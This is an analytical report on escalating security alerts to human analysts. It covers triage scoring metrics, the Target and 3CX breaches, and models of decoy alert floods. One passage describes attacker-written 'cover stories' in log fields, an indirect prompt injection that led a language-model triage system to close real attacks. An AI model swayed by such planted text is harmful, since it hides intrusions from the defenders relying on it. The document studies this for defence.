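# Escalating Security Alerts to Human Analysts When Attackers Can Manipulate the System

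## How security alerts are escalated or closed, and how the decision is scored

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. The tools produce an alert when a detection rule or statistical model matches activity that might be an attack. Triage is the first decision on an alert. The alert is either escalated, meaning sent to a human analyst for investigation, or closed as benign, usually with no further human review. SOCs receive far more alerts than their analysts can read, so software now does part of this work. Crowley reports that 79% of SOCs in the 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, used AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

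Attackers have an interest in the outcome of triage and some ways to influence it. An intruder can set off thousands of harmless alerts around the one that matters, learn which alerts a SOC ignores, or write misleading text into a log that a triage system will read. The adversarial load on a SOC consists of the alerts, or content inside alerts, that an attacker shapes in this way.

### From a log entry to an analyst

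*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, traces one intrusion minute by minute at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), an Illinois research facility with a nine-member SOC. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to an internal server through a Postgres database that had one username with no password. No rule matched that connection, so no alert fired. Two minutes later, the attacker downloaded three files to the server and began using it to scan outside machines, reaching 250 of them within five seconds. The scanning matched a rule, and the first alert fired at 03:44.

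Over the next three and a half hours, the intrusion produced 1,101 alerts, 1,069 of them for attempted web logins. NCSA's alerts go to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs, raises alerts and lets analysts search the evidence. At 07:11 an analyst recognised the intrusion and cut the server off. About an hour later, outside vendors confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious.

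Triage could not have caught the break-in itself, because there was no alert to escalate. Network alerts missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match to their alert data, and no triage policy could have caught those. About a month before the break-in, the same attacker had scanned NCSA on five days and raised five alerts, but outsiders scan the network constantly, so these were too weak a signal to draw attention.

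Since 2020, NCSA has used a device called the Black Hole Router to block the addresses behind certain high-confidence alerts without human involvement. It handled 44.9% of alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, leaving about 13,764 a day for the team, or about 1,500 per member.

Larger SOCs divide the human work into tiers. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes tier 1 as the stage that handles most alerts, where somebody checks each one against its local context, then closes it or passes it up for deeper analysis. When a language model takes over tier 1, escalation means passing the alert to a person. A benign alert escalated by mistake gets a second look, but if triage closes an alert about a real attack, nobody may look at it again. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey by the vendor Prophet Security,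 reports that 57% of teams using AI still require a human to review every verdict before closure.

### Why most alerts are benign

A detection rule matches a pattern, which rarely shows why someone acted as they did. Rule writers aim for broad coverage, so their rules repeatedly fire on ordinary work that looks like an attack. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed SOC practitioners for *99% False Positives*, and the practitioners attributed most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers, which are correct alarms explained by legitimate behaviour. For instance, a rule may correctly report a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it.

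Yang and colleagues found that 49% of 14.4 million NCSA alerts were benign triggers and 27% were failed attacks. Only 1,114 alerts, about 0.01%, were part of successful attacks. The researchers could not confidently explain the remaining 24%, which may include attacks the SOC missed. The data come from one research network, much of it deliberately open to outsiders, so the proportions may not hold at a bank.

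SOCs may label alerts about failed attacks differently. The SOC in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, counts an alert as a true positive only if investigating it led to an incident report, and it reports an incident only when at least one attack step succeeded. Another SOC might count an alert about a failed attack as a correct detection. The difference matters for decoy alerts, which attackers trigger to occupy analysts, because a decoy is malicious in origin but investigating it uncovers no compromise.

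### How many alerts arrive, and how many nobody investigates

Most current figures come from surveys by companies that sell triage software. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 North American practitioners for the vendor Crogl, as CIO Dive reports; TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) adds that an average of seven staff handle the alerts. Vectra AI surveyed 1,450 security professionals, according to Techzine. Prophet Security surveyed 282 people for its 2025 survey and 250 for its 2026 survey. SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs* covers the first, and Kohgadai describes the second. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a SANS paper, draws on SANS's own 2025 survey.

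| Who measured | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 (vendor) | 4,330 on average | 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2025 (vendor) | 2,992, down from 3,832 in 2024 | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 (vendor) | about 500 at smaller firms, near 3,000 at larger ones | 40% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 (vendor) | median about 100, mean near 1,000 | mean 28%, median 22% |
| SANS, as Fuchs reports it | upwards of 3,000 | nearly half, in many organisations |
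| Yang and colleagues, from logs | 24,965 network alerts (2020–2022) | not measured |

These numbers differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because vendors gain from alarming ones. Prophet's 2026 mean is about ten times its median, so a few very large organisations pull the average up. The surveys also count different things. NCSA's monitoring tool reports a scan of 200 machines as a single alert, and when Yang and colleagues split these combined alerts, their total rose from 14.4 million to 49 million. I would not treat any row as the typical load.

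The surveys all report a sizeable backlog, which is plausible given how long investigations take. Kohgadai gives a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation, so 100 alerts a day would take 75 hours, more than nine analysts' full shifts. In the same survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material.

### When an alert is worth a review

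Suppose triage estimates a probability *p* that an alert belongs to a real attack. Let *L* be the loss if the SOC misses the attack and *c* the cost of one review, which is mostly analyst time. Closing the alert then costs *pL* on average. Escalating it costs *c*, provided that the analyst recognises the attack in time to prevent the loss. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

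If a review costs $50 and a missed attack costs $500,000 (both figures are invented), the threshold is 0.0001, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an attack justifies a review. That probability is close to the share of NCSA's alerts that came from successful attacks. A SOC with these costs and unlimited analysts would review much of its queue. If analysts recognise only a fraction *d* of the attacks they review, the benefit falls to *dpL* and the threshold rises to *c*/(*dL*).

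The weak point is *L*, which is hard to estimate. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, propose scoring security tools in dollars but acknowledge that such models depend on inputs that users must estimate and often cannot validate. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the damage from a suppressed attack as unbounded. If taken literally, this would make the threshold zero and send every alert to an analyst, but in practice analysts' capacity limits how many alerts are escalated.

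Let *K* be the number of reviews that analysts can complete in a day. The best policy maximises the sum of *pL* − *c* over the escalated alerts, with at most *K* of them. The usual way to solve this is to put a price on each review slot, the shadow price λ, and escalate when

*pL* > *c* + λ.

If there are no more than *K* worthwhile alerts, λ is zero. If there are more, λ rises until only *K* alerts pass, and it then equals the value of one more review minus the cost of the analyst's time. If some reviews take much longer than others, λ should apply to each minute of review time instead of each review.

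A longer queue raises the threshold when capacity binds. With *L* fixed, suppose *N* alerts arrive, and let *G*(*t*) be the share with a probability above *t*. The threshold must satisfy *N* × *G*(*t*) = *K*, or *G*(*t*) = *K*/*N*. A larger *N* lowers *K*/*N*, and since *G* falls as *t* rises, *t* must go up. With 520 reviews a day, analysts see the top 5.2% of a queue of 10,000 alerts, but only the top 3.5% of a queue of 15,000 with the same mix. An alert that falls between those two cutoffs would be reviewed in the shorter queue but not in the longer one, even though the alert itself is the same. Extra alerts that score below the threshold don't raise it, because they never compete for a slot.

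Ndichu and colleagues define the aim differently, as suppressing as many alerts as possible while missing no more than a tolerable share of attacks, typically under 2% in production systems. This caps the miss rate and lets the workload vary. A SOC with a fixed staff has to cap the workload instead, so it may be unable to keep the miss rate within its limit when alerts surge.

Many teams do not estimate *p* and instead rely on the detection tool's severity label. In a vendor's analysis of 25 million alerts, published by The Hacker News (2026), nearly 1% of confirmed incidents had begun as low-severity or informational alerts. On laptops and other endpoints, the share was nearly 2%. Teams that use a fixed severity cut-off treat all such alerts as if *p* were zero. The vendor estimates that this amounts to about one real threat a week at an average organisation.

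### Scoring one day of triage

Suppose 20 of a day's 10,000 alerts come from attacks, and analysts have time for 520 reviews. Triage escalates 95% of the attack alerts and 5% of the benign ones. That means it escalates 19 attack alerts and closes 1, and escalates 499 benign alerts and closes 9,481. Analysts receive 518 alerts, two fewer than they can review, so the shadow price of analyst capacity is zero.

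| Measure | Definition | On this day |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | attack alerts escalated ÷ all attack alerts | 0.95 |
| False-negative rate | attack alerts closed ÷ all attack alerts | 0.05 |
| False-positive rate | benign alerts escalated ÷ all benign alerts | 0.05 |
| Precision | attack alerts escalated ÷ all alerts escalated | 3.7% |
| Investigation load | alerts escalated ÷ all alerts | 5.2% |
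| Negative predictive value | benign alerts closed ÷ all alerts closed | 0.9999 |
| R@B | share of attacks found before false positives exceed *B* a day | depends on the ranking |
| Time to triage | time from the alert firing to the decision on it | needs timestamps |

**Precision** is below 4% here, meaning that more than 96 of every 100 reviews find no attack, even though triage handles 95% of each class correctly. Benign alerts outnumber attack alerts by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate on benign alerts produces far more false alarms than detected attacks. Iannacone and Bridges describe how this misleads people who look only at the false-positive rate, which stays tiny for nearly any detector. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, triage would need a false-positive rate below 0.2%. At NCSA's base rate, the triage system in the example would find one real attack alert in about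 680 escalations. Accepting low precision can still be the right policy when a missed attack costs ten thousand times as much as a review. High precision can also mislead, because triage can easily achieve it by escalating only the single most obvious attack.

A system that escalates everything has perfect **recall**. Recall also depends on whether one counts alerts or attacks. The Postgres intrusion produced 1,101 alerts, and successful attacks produced 1,114 over the whole period. If Yang and colleagues counted the same way in both places, a system could escalate the Postgres alerts, close the other 13, and have 99% recall on alerts, no matter which attacks those 13 came from. Closing a thousand of the Postgres alerts, on the other hand, would have sharply lowered recall on alerts but done no harm if a few of the rest had reached an analyst promptly.

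*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a study in a simulated environment, therefore counts alerts and attack cases separately. It measures recall over attack cases, each of which may produce many alerts. Closing an attack alert is an error, but losing an attack case is a worse one. A case is lost when the detectors caught the attack but triage closed all of its alerts, leaving none in the analysts' queue.

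The **false-negative rate** is one minus recall on alerts and has the same defects. It needs to be reported with the **investigation load**, the share of all alerts escalated, because a system can usually miss fewer attacks by escalating more alerts. Tsegai and colleagues report both for their triage agent, which missed 3.1% of attack alerts while escalating 18.4% of all alerts. Investigation load is also insufficient alone, because a system that closes every alert has a load of zero.

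**Negative predictive value** is the most misleading figure because it sounds like the probability that closing an alert was safe. It exceeds 0.999 in the example, but a system that closed all 10,000 alerts without looking at them would miss every attack and still score 0.998.

**R@B**, recall within an alert budget, measures the share of attacks a system finds within the number of false positives analysts have time for. To compute it, one ranks alerts by score and works down the list until false positives exceed *B* a day. Iannacone and Bridges note that a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US defence research agency, already plotted detection against false alarms per day, because hundreds a day made a system almost unusable. In Canale's simulation, simple signature rules find 73% of attacks but produce 4,640 false positives a day. Within a budget of 100, they find 1%. A method that combines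 weak signals about the same user or machine, and gives rare signals more weight, finds 49% within a budget of ten.

R@B can still overstate how well a system performs. It picks the best threshold after the fact, using labels that no working SOC has, so Canale also tests thresholds fixed in advance. Scale also affects the result. In the same simulation, making the fleet ten times as large halved recall within the budget. If a tester labels decoys as attacks instead of false positives, they don't count against the system, although each one takes up an analyst's time.

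Any score of this kind needs to be compared with that of a simple baseline. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for security, ranked groups of alerts and measured how many attack-related groups fell within a 25% review budget. The paper's main model placed 6.0% of them within the budget, while sorting the groups by number of alerts alone placed 42.4%. A random selection would be expected to catch about 25%, so the model's ranking was worse than chance on these inputs, which held little beyond the alert signatures and coarse counts. However, sorting by count is vulnerable to manipulation, because an attacker who can trigger alerts can also inflate the count.

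**Time to triage** matters because intruders can spread quickly. Kohgadai cites CrowdStrike's figure of 29 minutes for the average breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to other machines. But a short time to triage helps only if the decision is right, and a system can achieve a very short average by closing every alert immediately. The mean alone also doesn't show how uneven the delays are. In Kohgadai's survey, the wait before an analyst picks up an alert has a mean of 55 minutes and a median of 23.

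#### The same day with decoys

Now an attacker adds 5,000 decoys, and triage escalates 20% of them. The analysts' queue grows by 1,000 alerts to about 1,518, but they can still read only 520. If they pick those 520 at random, each escalated alert has a 34% chance of being read. On average, they read between six and seven of the 19 attack alerts in the queue, about a third of the original 20.

The triage scores barely reflect this. Recall stays at 0.95 and the false-negative rate at 0.05, because triage treats the attack alerts exactly as before. Negative predictive value improves slightly, since triage correctly closes 4,000 more harmless alerts. Precision falls to 1.3% and the investigation load doubles to 10%, but neither measures how many attack alerts went unread. The share of attack alerts that a person read shows the failure. Ndichu and colleagues define a related quantity, the uninvestigated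 rate, as the share of all alerts on which nobody makes a decision.

Reading alerts in random order falls between two extremes. If analysts work from the highest score down and every decoy scores below the 518 original escalations, they read all 518 and the flood has no effect. If the 1,000 escalated decoys all score above the real attacks, analysts spend the whole day on decoys and read no attack alerts. The result of random reading also looks better when counting attacks instead of alerts. If an attack has five alerts, each with an independent one-in-three chance of being read, there is roughly an 86% chance that analysts read at least one. But alerts from the same attack tend to resemble each other, so assuming independence probably overstates that chance.

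### Three ways to apply adversarial load

The condition *pL* > *c* + λ is a convenient way to sort what an attacker can do.

**Adding alerts** raises λ. The attacker leaves the real attack unchanged and makes review slots scarce. NCSA has had similar surges, though as far as is known nobody intended them as a distraction. In early 2018 a new variant of the Mirai botnet scanned NCSA's network heavily, and in early 2022 scans for the Log4j vulnerability contributed to further peaks. Automatic blocking and grouping repeated scans into one alert absorb much of the crudest traffic, so a useful decoy has to resemble something that triage escalates. Formal models of decoy floods quantify the burden this places on each side.

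**Adapting to known priorities** means choosing an attack whose alerts the SOC already ranks low or has switched off. Prophet's 2025 survey found that 57% of organisations suppress detection rules to reduce their load. Francis Odum, an industry analyst quoted in SecurityWeek, regards each silenced rule as a gap that attackers can probe. Staffing hours also reflect a SOC's priorities. Yang and colleagues found that more attacks began outside NCSA's working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. They had no evidence that attackers chose those hours deliberately, and time zones could explain the pattern.

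**Shaping the evidence** lowers the estimate of *p* for a real attack. Some log fields contain text that the attacker wrote, and the triage system reads it along with the rest of the log. Canale tested cover stories, which are innocent explanations placed in such fields, and found that they led a language model to close even more real attacks. Cover stories are a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in data that a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted context. Older classifiers have a similar weakness, because an attacker who understands the model can craft an attack with the features of harmless activity.

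Hiring more analysts lowers λ and reduces the harm from a flood of alerts, but it doesn't help when forged text has already caused an alert to be closed.

Researchers have seldom tested triage systems against an opponent who does any of this and adapts to the defence. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 records from 2015 to 2026, including 87 core studies of systems that filter, rank or correlate alerts or assist analysts with them. They found that few works included adversarial evaluation, and they describe the studies of triage and of language-model assistance, which make up 46 of the 87, as mostly lacking any test against an adaptive adversary. Only 9 of the 87 studies drew on real SOC alert data or deployment, while 65 used public benchmarks or simulations with explicit threats and 13 had weaker evidence.

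The survey's search closed in April 2026, and with three exceptions it admitted unreviewed preprints to the core set only if they already had ten citations, so it will have missed some of the newest work on language models. Its authors also wrote five of the core studies, though they report that leaving those out does not change the pattern. The main exception to that pattern they name among detection systems is R-CAID, which traces suspicious activity on a machine back to its root cause. Its AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above benign activity (1.0 is perfect), fell from 0.99 to 0.94 when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

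## Target and 3CX: alerts that fired and were set aside

In the breaches at Target in 2013 and 3CX in 2023, security tools detected the attack early, but the alerts did not lead to a timely response. At Target, a US retailer, monitoring staff escalated an alert, but the team that received it did not act. 3CX, which makes business phone software, judged the alerts to be false positives after a brief check and learned the extent of the attack from outside researchers. Better triage might have helped 3CX and its customers, but it would have done little for Target, where the alert had already reached the right people.

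### Target: an escalated alert that nobody acted on

The main official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Committee staff compiled it from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its forensic examination. For the alerts, they relied heavily on Bloomberg Businessweek. Its reporters spoke to more than ten former Target employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the hack, according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014). The account of the alerts therefore comes mostly from unnamed insiders.

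The attackers reportedly entered Target's network on 12 November 2013 with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor, which had remote access for billing and project management. They first tested malware on a small number of checkout terminals, where it copied card details from memory as customers paid, and by 30 November they had infected most of Target's terminals. To get the data out, they installed a second kind of malware on an internal server, disguised as a legitimate IT management product.

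Two tools flagged that server. Symantec's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour around 28 November. FireEye, a malware detection system, raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed a version of the second malware, on 30 November and again around midnight on 2 December. Security specialists in Bangalore who monitored Target's logs found the 30 November alerts and notified the company's security team in Minneapolis, according to a Businessweek report relayed by Banker & Tradesman.

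It is less clear whether the December alerts also reached Minneapolis at the time. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014), Target's investigators found both sets of alerts in the logs only after the Justice Department contacted the company in mid-December.

The Minneapolis team did not react to the first warning. The Senate Commerce Committee staff did not establish who made that decision or why. They suggested that a team used to frequent alarms might have taken the warning for a false positive because FireEye gave the malware the generic name "malware.binary". FireEye could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to.

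The first FireEye alert came about two days before the attackers began sending card data out of the network on 2 December. Over the next two weeks they moved 11 gigabytes, sending it between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to blend in with normal traffic. The Justice Department notified Target on 12 December, and three days later the company confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware.

The attackers took about 40 million card numbers and the personal information of up to 70 million customers. By 1 February 2014, Target had spent more than $61 million on its response, and it faced over 90 lawsuits, according to BGR's *It Turns Out Target Could Have Easily Prevented Its Massive Security Breach*. It is unclear how much of this a prompt response would have prevented. Stopping the transfers on 30 November could have kept the card data inside the network, but public reports do not explain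 how the attackers reached the 70 million customer records.

The 30 November alert would count as a success when calculating recall, because someone escalated it. The failure shows up only in what happened afterwards, such as the 15 days between the first FireEye alert and the removal of the malware. A SOC that measures only triage could go through a breach like Target's without any of its scores getting worse.

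### 3CX: eight days of apparent false positives

The attack on 3CX was a supply chain attack, in which attackers tamper with a product before it reaches customers. It began in 2022, when a 3CX employee installed another company's financial trading program, X_TRADER, on a personal computer. The installer came from that company's website and had a valid digital signature, but it contained malware.

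3CX hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and published the firm's findings in *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*. The attackers stole the employee's work credentials and entered the company network two days after infecting the computer. They eventually took over the systems that 3CX used to build its Windows and Mac apps. Mandiant linked the attackers to North Korea with high confidence. According to Krebs on Security (2023), this was the first time Mandiant had seen one software supply chain attack lead to another.

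The first warnings came on 22 March 2023, when SentinelOne, whose software protects individual machines, recorded a spike in detections of the 3CX desktop app and quarantined it by default. The security company Sophos says 3CX users began discussing that day whether their security products were raising false positives. Several other products flagged the app before the end of the month. Help Net Security's *3CX customers targeted via trojanized desktop app* reports that customers who asked about this on 3CX's forum were told the products were wrong.

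3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told reporters that the company did not react because security products often flagged internet phone apps. "We didn't take it that seriously," he said in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*. The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, and none of them flagged it then or in a second check a few days later, according to an email from Galea summarised in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). ReversingLabs, a software analysis company, later wrote that 3CX had at first advised users to whitelist the app, which means telling their security tools to stop blocking it.

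On 29 March, seven days after the first detections, CrowdStrike, Sophos and SentinelOne confirmed the threat in published warnings. Galea said the problem was reported to 3CX that evening, according to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*. He publicly confirmed the compromise the next day.

The delay mattered because the app kept spreading. Thick (2023) reported in *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert* that one small Australian IT provider's SentinelOne software flagged the app on a Sunday night and in many cases uninstalled it. The app still spread among the provider's phone clients for roughly 40 hours between the following Tuesday and Thursday.

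The final harm is harder to measure than at Target. Galea thought hundreds of thousands of people had probably downloaded the update, but in many customers' networks the malicious code never became active. ReversingLabs reports that the attackers seem to have been after a select group of cryptocurrency companies.

### Why the evidence pointed the wrong way

A digital signature normally shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but neither assurance held here. The attackers controlled 3CX's build systems, so the company's own process signed malicious code with its genuine certificate. They also hid encrypted code in a Microsoft library by appending it to the part of the file that holds the signature, and Windows still reported the signature as valid. The researcher Patrick Wardle noted in CyberScoop that Apple had also checked the Mac installer for malware and found none.

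Other reassuring signs were just as weak. The malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers, according to Huntress, a company that monitors its customers' machines for intrusions. An analyst who watched the app's network traffic during that week would probably have seen nothing wrong. The app also kept working normally, so users had no reason of their own to complain.

Evidence is useful for triage when it is more likely under one explanation than the other. The judgements in this table are inferences from the published accounts.

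| Evidence | If the alert was a false positive | If attackers had tampered with the app |
|---|---|---|
| Valid 3CX signature | expected | expected, because 3CX's build process signed the malicious code |
| Clean VirusTotal result | expected | likely, if the malware is new |
| No suspicious traffic for a week | expected | expected, because the malware slept |
| Alerts start with a new version | common | expected |
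| Several vendors' products flag the app | less common | likely |
| Microsoft library altered after signing | very unlikely | present |
| Contact with the attackers' servers | very unlikely | expected after the delay |

The first four rows barely distinguish the two explanations, yet they include most of the evidence 3CX and its customers had. A signature is good evidence that an app isn't a fake copy distributed by somebody else, but it gives almost no indication of whether the supplier itself has been compromised.

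Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that attackers have tampered with a new software version that sets off a burst of alerts. A valid signature is equally likely whether or not they have, so it doesn't change that chance. If 80% of tampered apps and 95% of harmless ones get a clean VirusTotal result, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 1 in 1,200. That is still above the 1 in 10,000 threshold for review in the earlier cost example. But if a triage system wrongly treated a valid signature as 100 times more likely for a harmless app, its estimate would fall to about 1 in 120,000 and it would close the alert.

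Repeating the VirusTotal check added little for a similar reason. A second clean result a few days later provides some new evidence because antivirus companies update their engines, but it mostly repeats the same test on the same file. SentinelOne had reacted to the app's behaviour, and a clean file scan cannot show that the behaviour was harmless.

### What an automated triage system would have seen

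No one has published a test of an automated triage system on either set of alerts, so we can only infer what such a system would have done.

At Target, the case for escalation was strong by 30 November. FireEye had marked its alert as urgent, and Symantec had flagged the same server about two days earlier. A system that grouped alerts by machine could have shown an analyst both, which would have been far more informative than the name "malware.binary". FireEye had also identified the outside servers that would receive the stolen data. The Bangalore specialists had already escalated, as a competent system probably would have on this evidence, so at best automation would have given Minneapolis a clearer message.

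Target needed a fallback for when the team did not respond. The system could have sent the alert to a more senior person after a few hours, or required someone to record a reason for closing it. Automatic deletion would have removed the data-stealing malware without waiting for anyone, but it would not have ended the intrusion, because the checkout terminals would still have been infected and the attackers would still have had access to the network. They updated the data-stealing malware twice within about three days, so they might well have tried to install it again.

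The decision would have been harder for an automated system at a 3CX customer. On 22 March it would have received a behavioural alert about a widely used app that had a valid signature and came through the supplier's normal update process. A search for context would have found other users discussing false positives and, before long, reassurances from 3CX. A rule that closed alerts about validly signed software would have closed all of these alerts. A language model that gave weight to 3CX's statements would have repeated the company's mistake, since 3CX had based them on much the same evidence.

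The best reason to escalate in the first week was that products from several vendors had flagged the same new version. Separate vendors can make the same mistake, particularly about phone apps, but matching alerts from several of them are less likely to be a false alarm than a single alert. This would have justified investigating and pausing installation of the update, even if it did not prove an attack.

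The next step would have been to compare the new version with the previous one. ReversingLabs' *Red flags flew over software supply chain-compromised 3CX update* reports that this comparison showed someone had altered the Microsoft library after Microsoft signed it, which would not normally happen in a build. The files in an app of this type usually carry the same build time, but one library's was 18 days earlier than the rest. ReversingLabs has an interest in presenting these signs as obvious, because it sells software that makes such comparisons and 3CX later became a customer. 3CX was much better placed than most of its customers to make the comparison.

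Stronger evidence appeared once the malware became active. WA SOC's *3CX Active Intrusion Campaign* (2023), a Western Australian government advisory, listed contact with attacker-controlled servers, delivery of further malware, and attackers operating some machines by hand. Any one of these would have justified immediate escalation. A customer that had followed the advice to whitelist the app might never have received those later alerts, depending on how broadly its tools applied the exception. Closing one alert about a trusted program is therefore safer for a SOC than silencing all future alerts about it.

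Escalating an alert is also much less disruptive to customers than blocking the software. Huntress decided against disconnecting affected machines from the network because its customers could have lost phone service. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack*, a promotional account, claims that the company's automated system blocked the update days before the public warnings. Customers complained about blocked call centres, and some overrode the block. The company's researchers needed almost a day to understand what the system had detected. If the account is accurate, the automated system was right and some of the people who overrode it were wrong, which complicates any simple argument for human review.

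*Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses 3CX to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence, and proposes four tests for AI agents before they close alerts. This is a vendor executive's opinion, and people rather than AI agents made the mistake at 3CX. The case does support the narrower requirement that a system should not close an alert solely because the software comes from a trusted source.

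Neither breach shows that SOCs should believe every alert. Both are well known because the alerts turned out to be correct, and in Galea's experience, warnings about phone apps were often wrong. In the same week as the 3CX disclosure, Microsoft Defender wrongly flagged many Zoom links as malicious. Euro Security's *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software* notes that this flooded security teams with alerts and may have led them to ignore valid ones.

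## Flooding analysts with decoy alerts

The false Zoom warnings that flooded security teams in the week of the 3CX disclosure were an accident. An attacker could overload analysts on purpose, using decoys as cover for a real attack. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, called this an informational denial-of-service attack. It resembles an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which sends a server so many requests that it cannot serve its real users, but it uses up analysts' attention instead. Their companion paper on defence, *RADAMS* (2021), gives the example of an attacker who keeps entering wrong passwords for a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor.

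The practice of deliberately causing false alarms is older than its name. In 2001 and 2003, researchers published tools that made Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, raise false alarms by producing traffic that matched its signatures. Those tools exploited weaknesses in the detector, whereas Huang and Zhu, engineers at New York University, modelled the analyst.

### From arriving alerts to a risk score

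In the basic model, attacks arrive one at a time. Each is either real or a decoy, and each raises exactly one alert. The alert carries a category label, such as the layer of the network where the attack occurred, but doesn't reveal whether the attack was real. The model has no ordinary false alarms, although benign triggers made up about half of the alerts at NCSA.

The sequence of labels follows a semi-Markov process. The next label depends on the current one and on whether the current attack is a decoy, but not on anything earlier. The time until the next alert is random and can depend on the same two things. It does not have to follow a particular distribution, so the model can represent bursts as well as steady traffic.

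In one model, a single analyst reviews one alert at a time and switches to each new alert that catches their attention, leaving the current review unfinished. The probability of a correct decision rises in steps with the time spent on the alert. In the simplest version, which has one step, the analyst has no chance of deciding correctly until a required time has passed, and a fixed chance after that.

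The proposed defence highlights every *m*-th alert and makes the others inconspicuous, for instance by muting their sound or showing them in a lighter colour. The analyst can work on a highlighted alert until the next highlighted one arrives. The system marks the alerts in between as "unknown". Other analysts could review them, but Huang and Zhu expect that in practice the SOC will have too few people and will dismiss these alerts.

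The risk score adds a fixed penalty for every unresolved alert, whether the system held it back or the analyst ran out of time. It adds another penalty for each wrong decision and subtracts a reward for each correct one. Penalties in later reviews count for less. The fixed penalty is the same for a decoy as for a real attack, so the score mostly measures unresolved alerts and measures missed attacks only indirectly.

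### Why showing fewer alerts can help

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and a new alert arrives every five minutes. An analyst who switches to each new alert as it arrives never finishes a review. If the system shows only every third alert, the analyst has 15 minutes for each and finishes all the alerts they see.

These invented figures are reasonable for serious alerts. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on using language models to investigate attacks, reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert and that filtering still leaves hundreds of high-priority alerts a day. One alert every five minutes is 288 a day, which is consistent with that volume.

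In practice alerts arrive irregularly. If they arrive at random with the same average gap, as in Huang and Zhu's own case study, the analyst finishes a highlighted alert only when fewer than *m* new alerts arrive during the time the review needs. Let *a* be the average number of arrivals in that time, which is three here. The chance of finishing is

*F*(*m*) = e^(−*a*) × (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*m*−1)/(*m*−1)!).

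The analyst sees one alert in *m*, so they finish *F*(*m*)/*m* of everything that arrives.

| Alerts shown | Chance of finishing a shown alert | Finished per 100 arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Every one | 5% | 5 |
| Every second | 20% | 10 |
| Every third | 42% | 14 |
| Every fifth | 82% | 16 |
| Every tenth | 99.9% | 10 |

If the real attack is equally likely to be any of the alerts, showing every fifth alert roughly triples the chance that the analyst finishes reviewing the real one, from 5% to 16%. Showing every tenth is worse than showing every fifth, because the analyst finishes early and then has to wait. With these random arrivals, holding alerts back helps only if *a* is above one, that is, if more than one new alert arrives on average during a review. Only the product of arrival rate and review time matters, so a tool that halves review time offsets a doubling of the arrival rate.

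The benefit of hiding some alerts depends on the strong assumption that an analyst abandons a review whenever a new alert appears and gains nothing from the unfinished work. If analysts could ignore the interruption, or return later to where they stopped, showing every alert would do much less harm. Another assumption is that hiding an alert is no worse than the analyst opening and abandoning it. But an experienced analyst might recognise an obvious attack within seconds, which they can't do if the alert is hidden.

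Another, simpler remedy is to stop new alerts from interrupting reviews. An analyst who finishes each review before looking at the next alert would complete about 33 of every 100, twice as many as under the best highlighting rule in the table. The queue would still grow, but the system would not need to hide any alerts.

### The result on deliberate inattention

Huang and Zhu tested the highlighting rule numerically with three category labels and randomly timed arrivals. Decoys made up 60% of the attacks. Given enough time, the analyst recognised every decoy and 90% of real attacks. The probability of failing to reach a correct decision on a highlighted alert fell towards 4% as *m* increased, whether attacks arrived at a rate of one or three per unit of time. The remaining 4% is due to the analyst misjudging a tenth of the real attacks. The calculation covers only highlighted alerts, so a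 SOC could reach this figure by hiding nearly every alert.

The risk score includes the hidden alerts. When the penalty for an unresolved alert was much larger than the reward for a correct decision, risk was lowest if the system showed every alert. When the two were similar in size, risk fell as *m* rose to about four, then climbed as *m* rose further. Huang and Zhu call this U-shaped pattern the "law of rational risk-reduction inattention", though the result comes from one numerical case.

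The dependence on costs comes partly from the score discounting them by review instead of by time or alert. A review that spans five alerts therefore includes the costs of all five but counts as a single step, which makes holding alerts back look costly.

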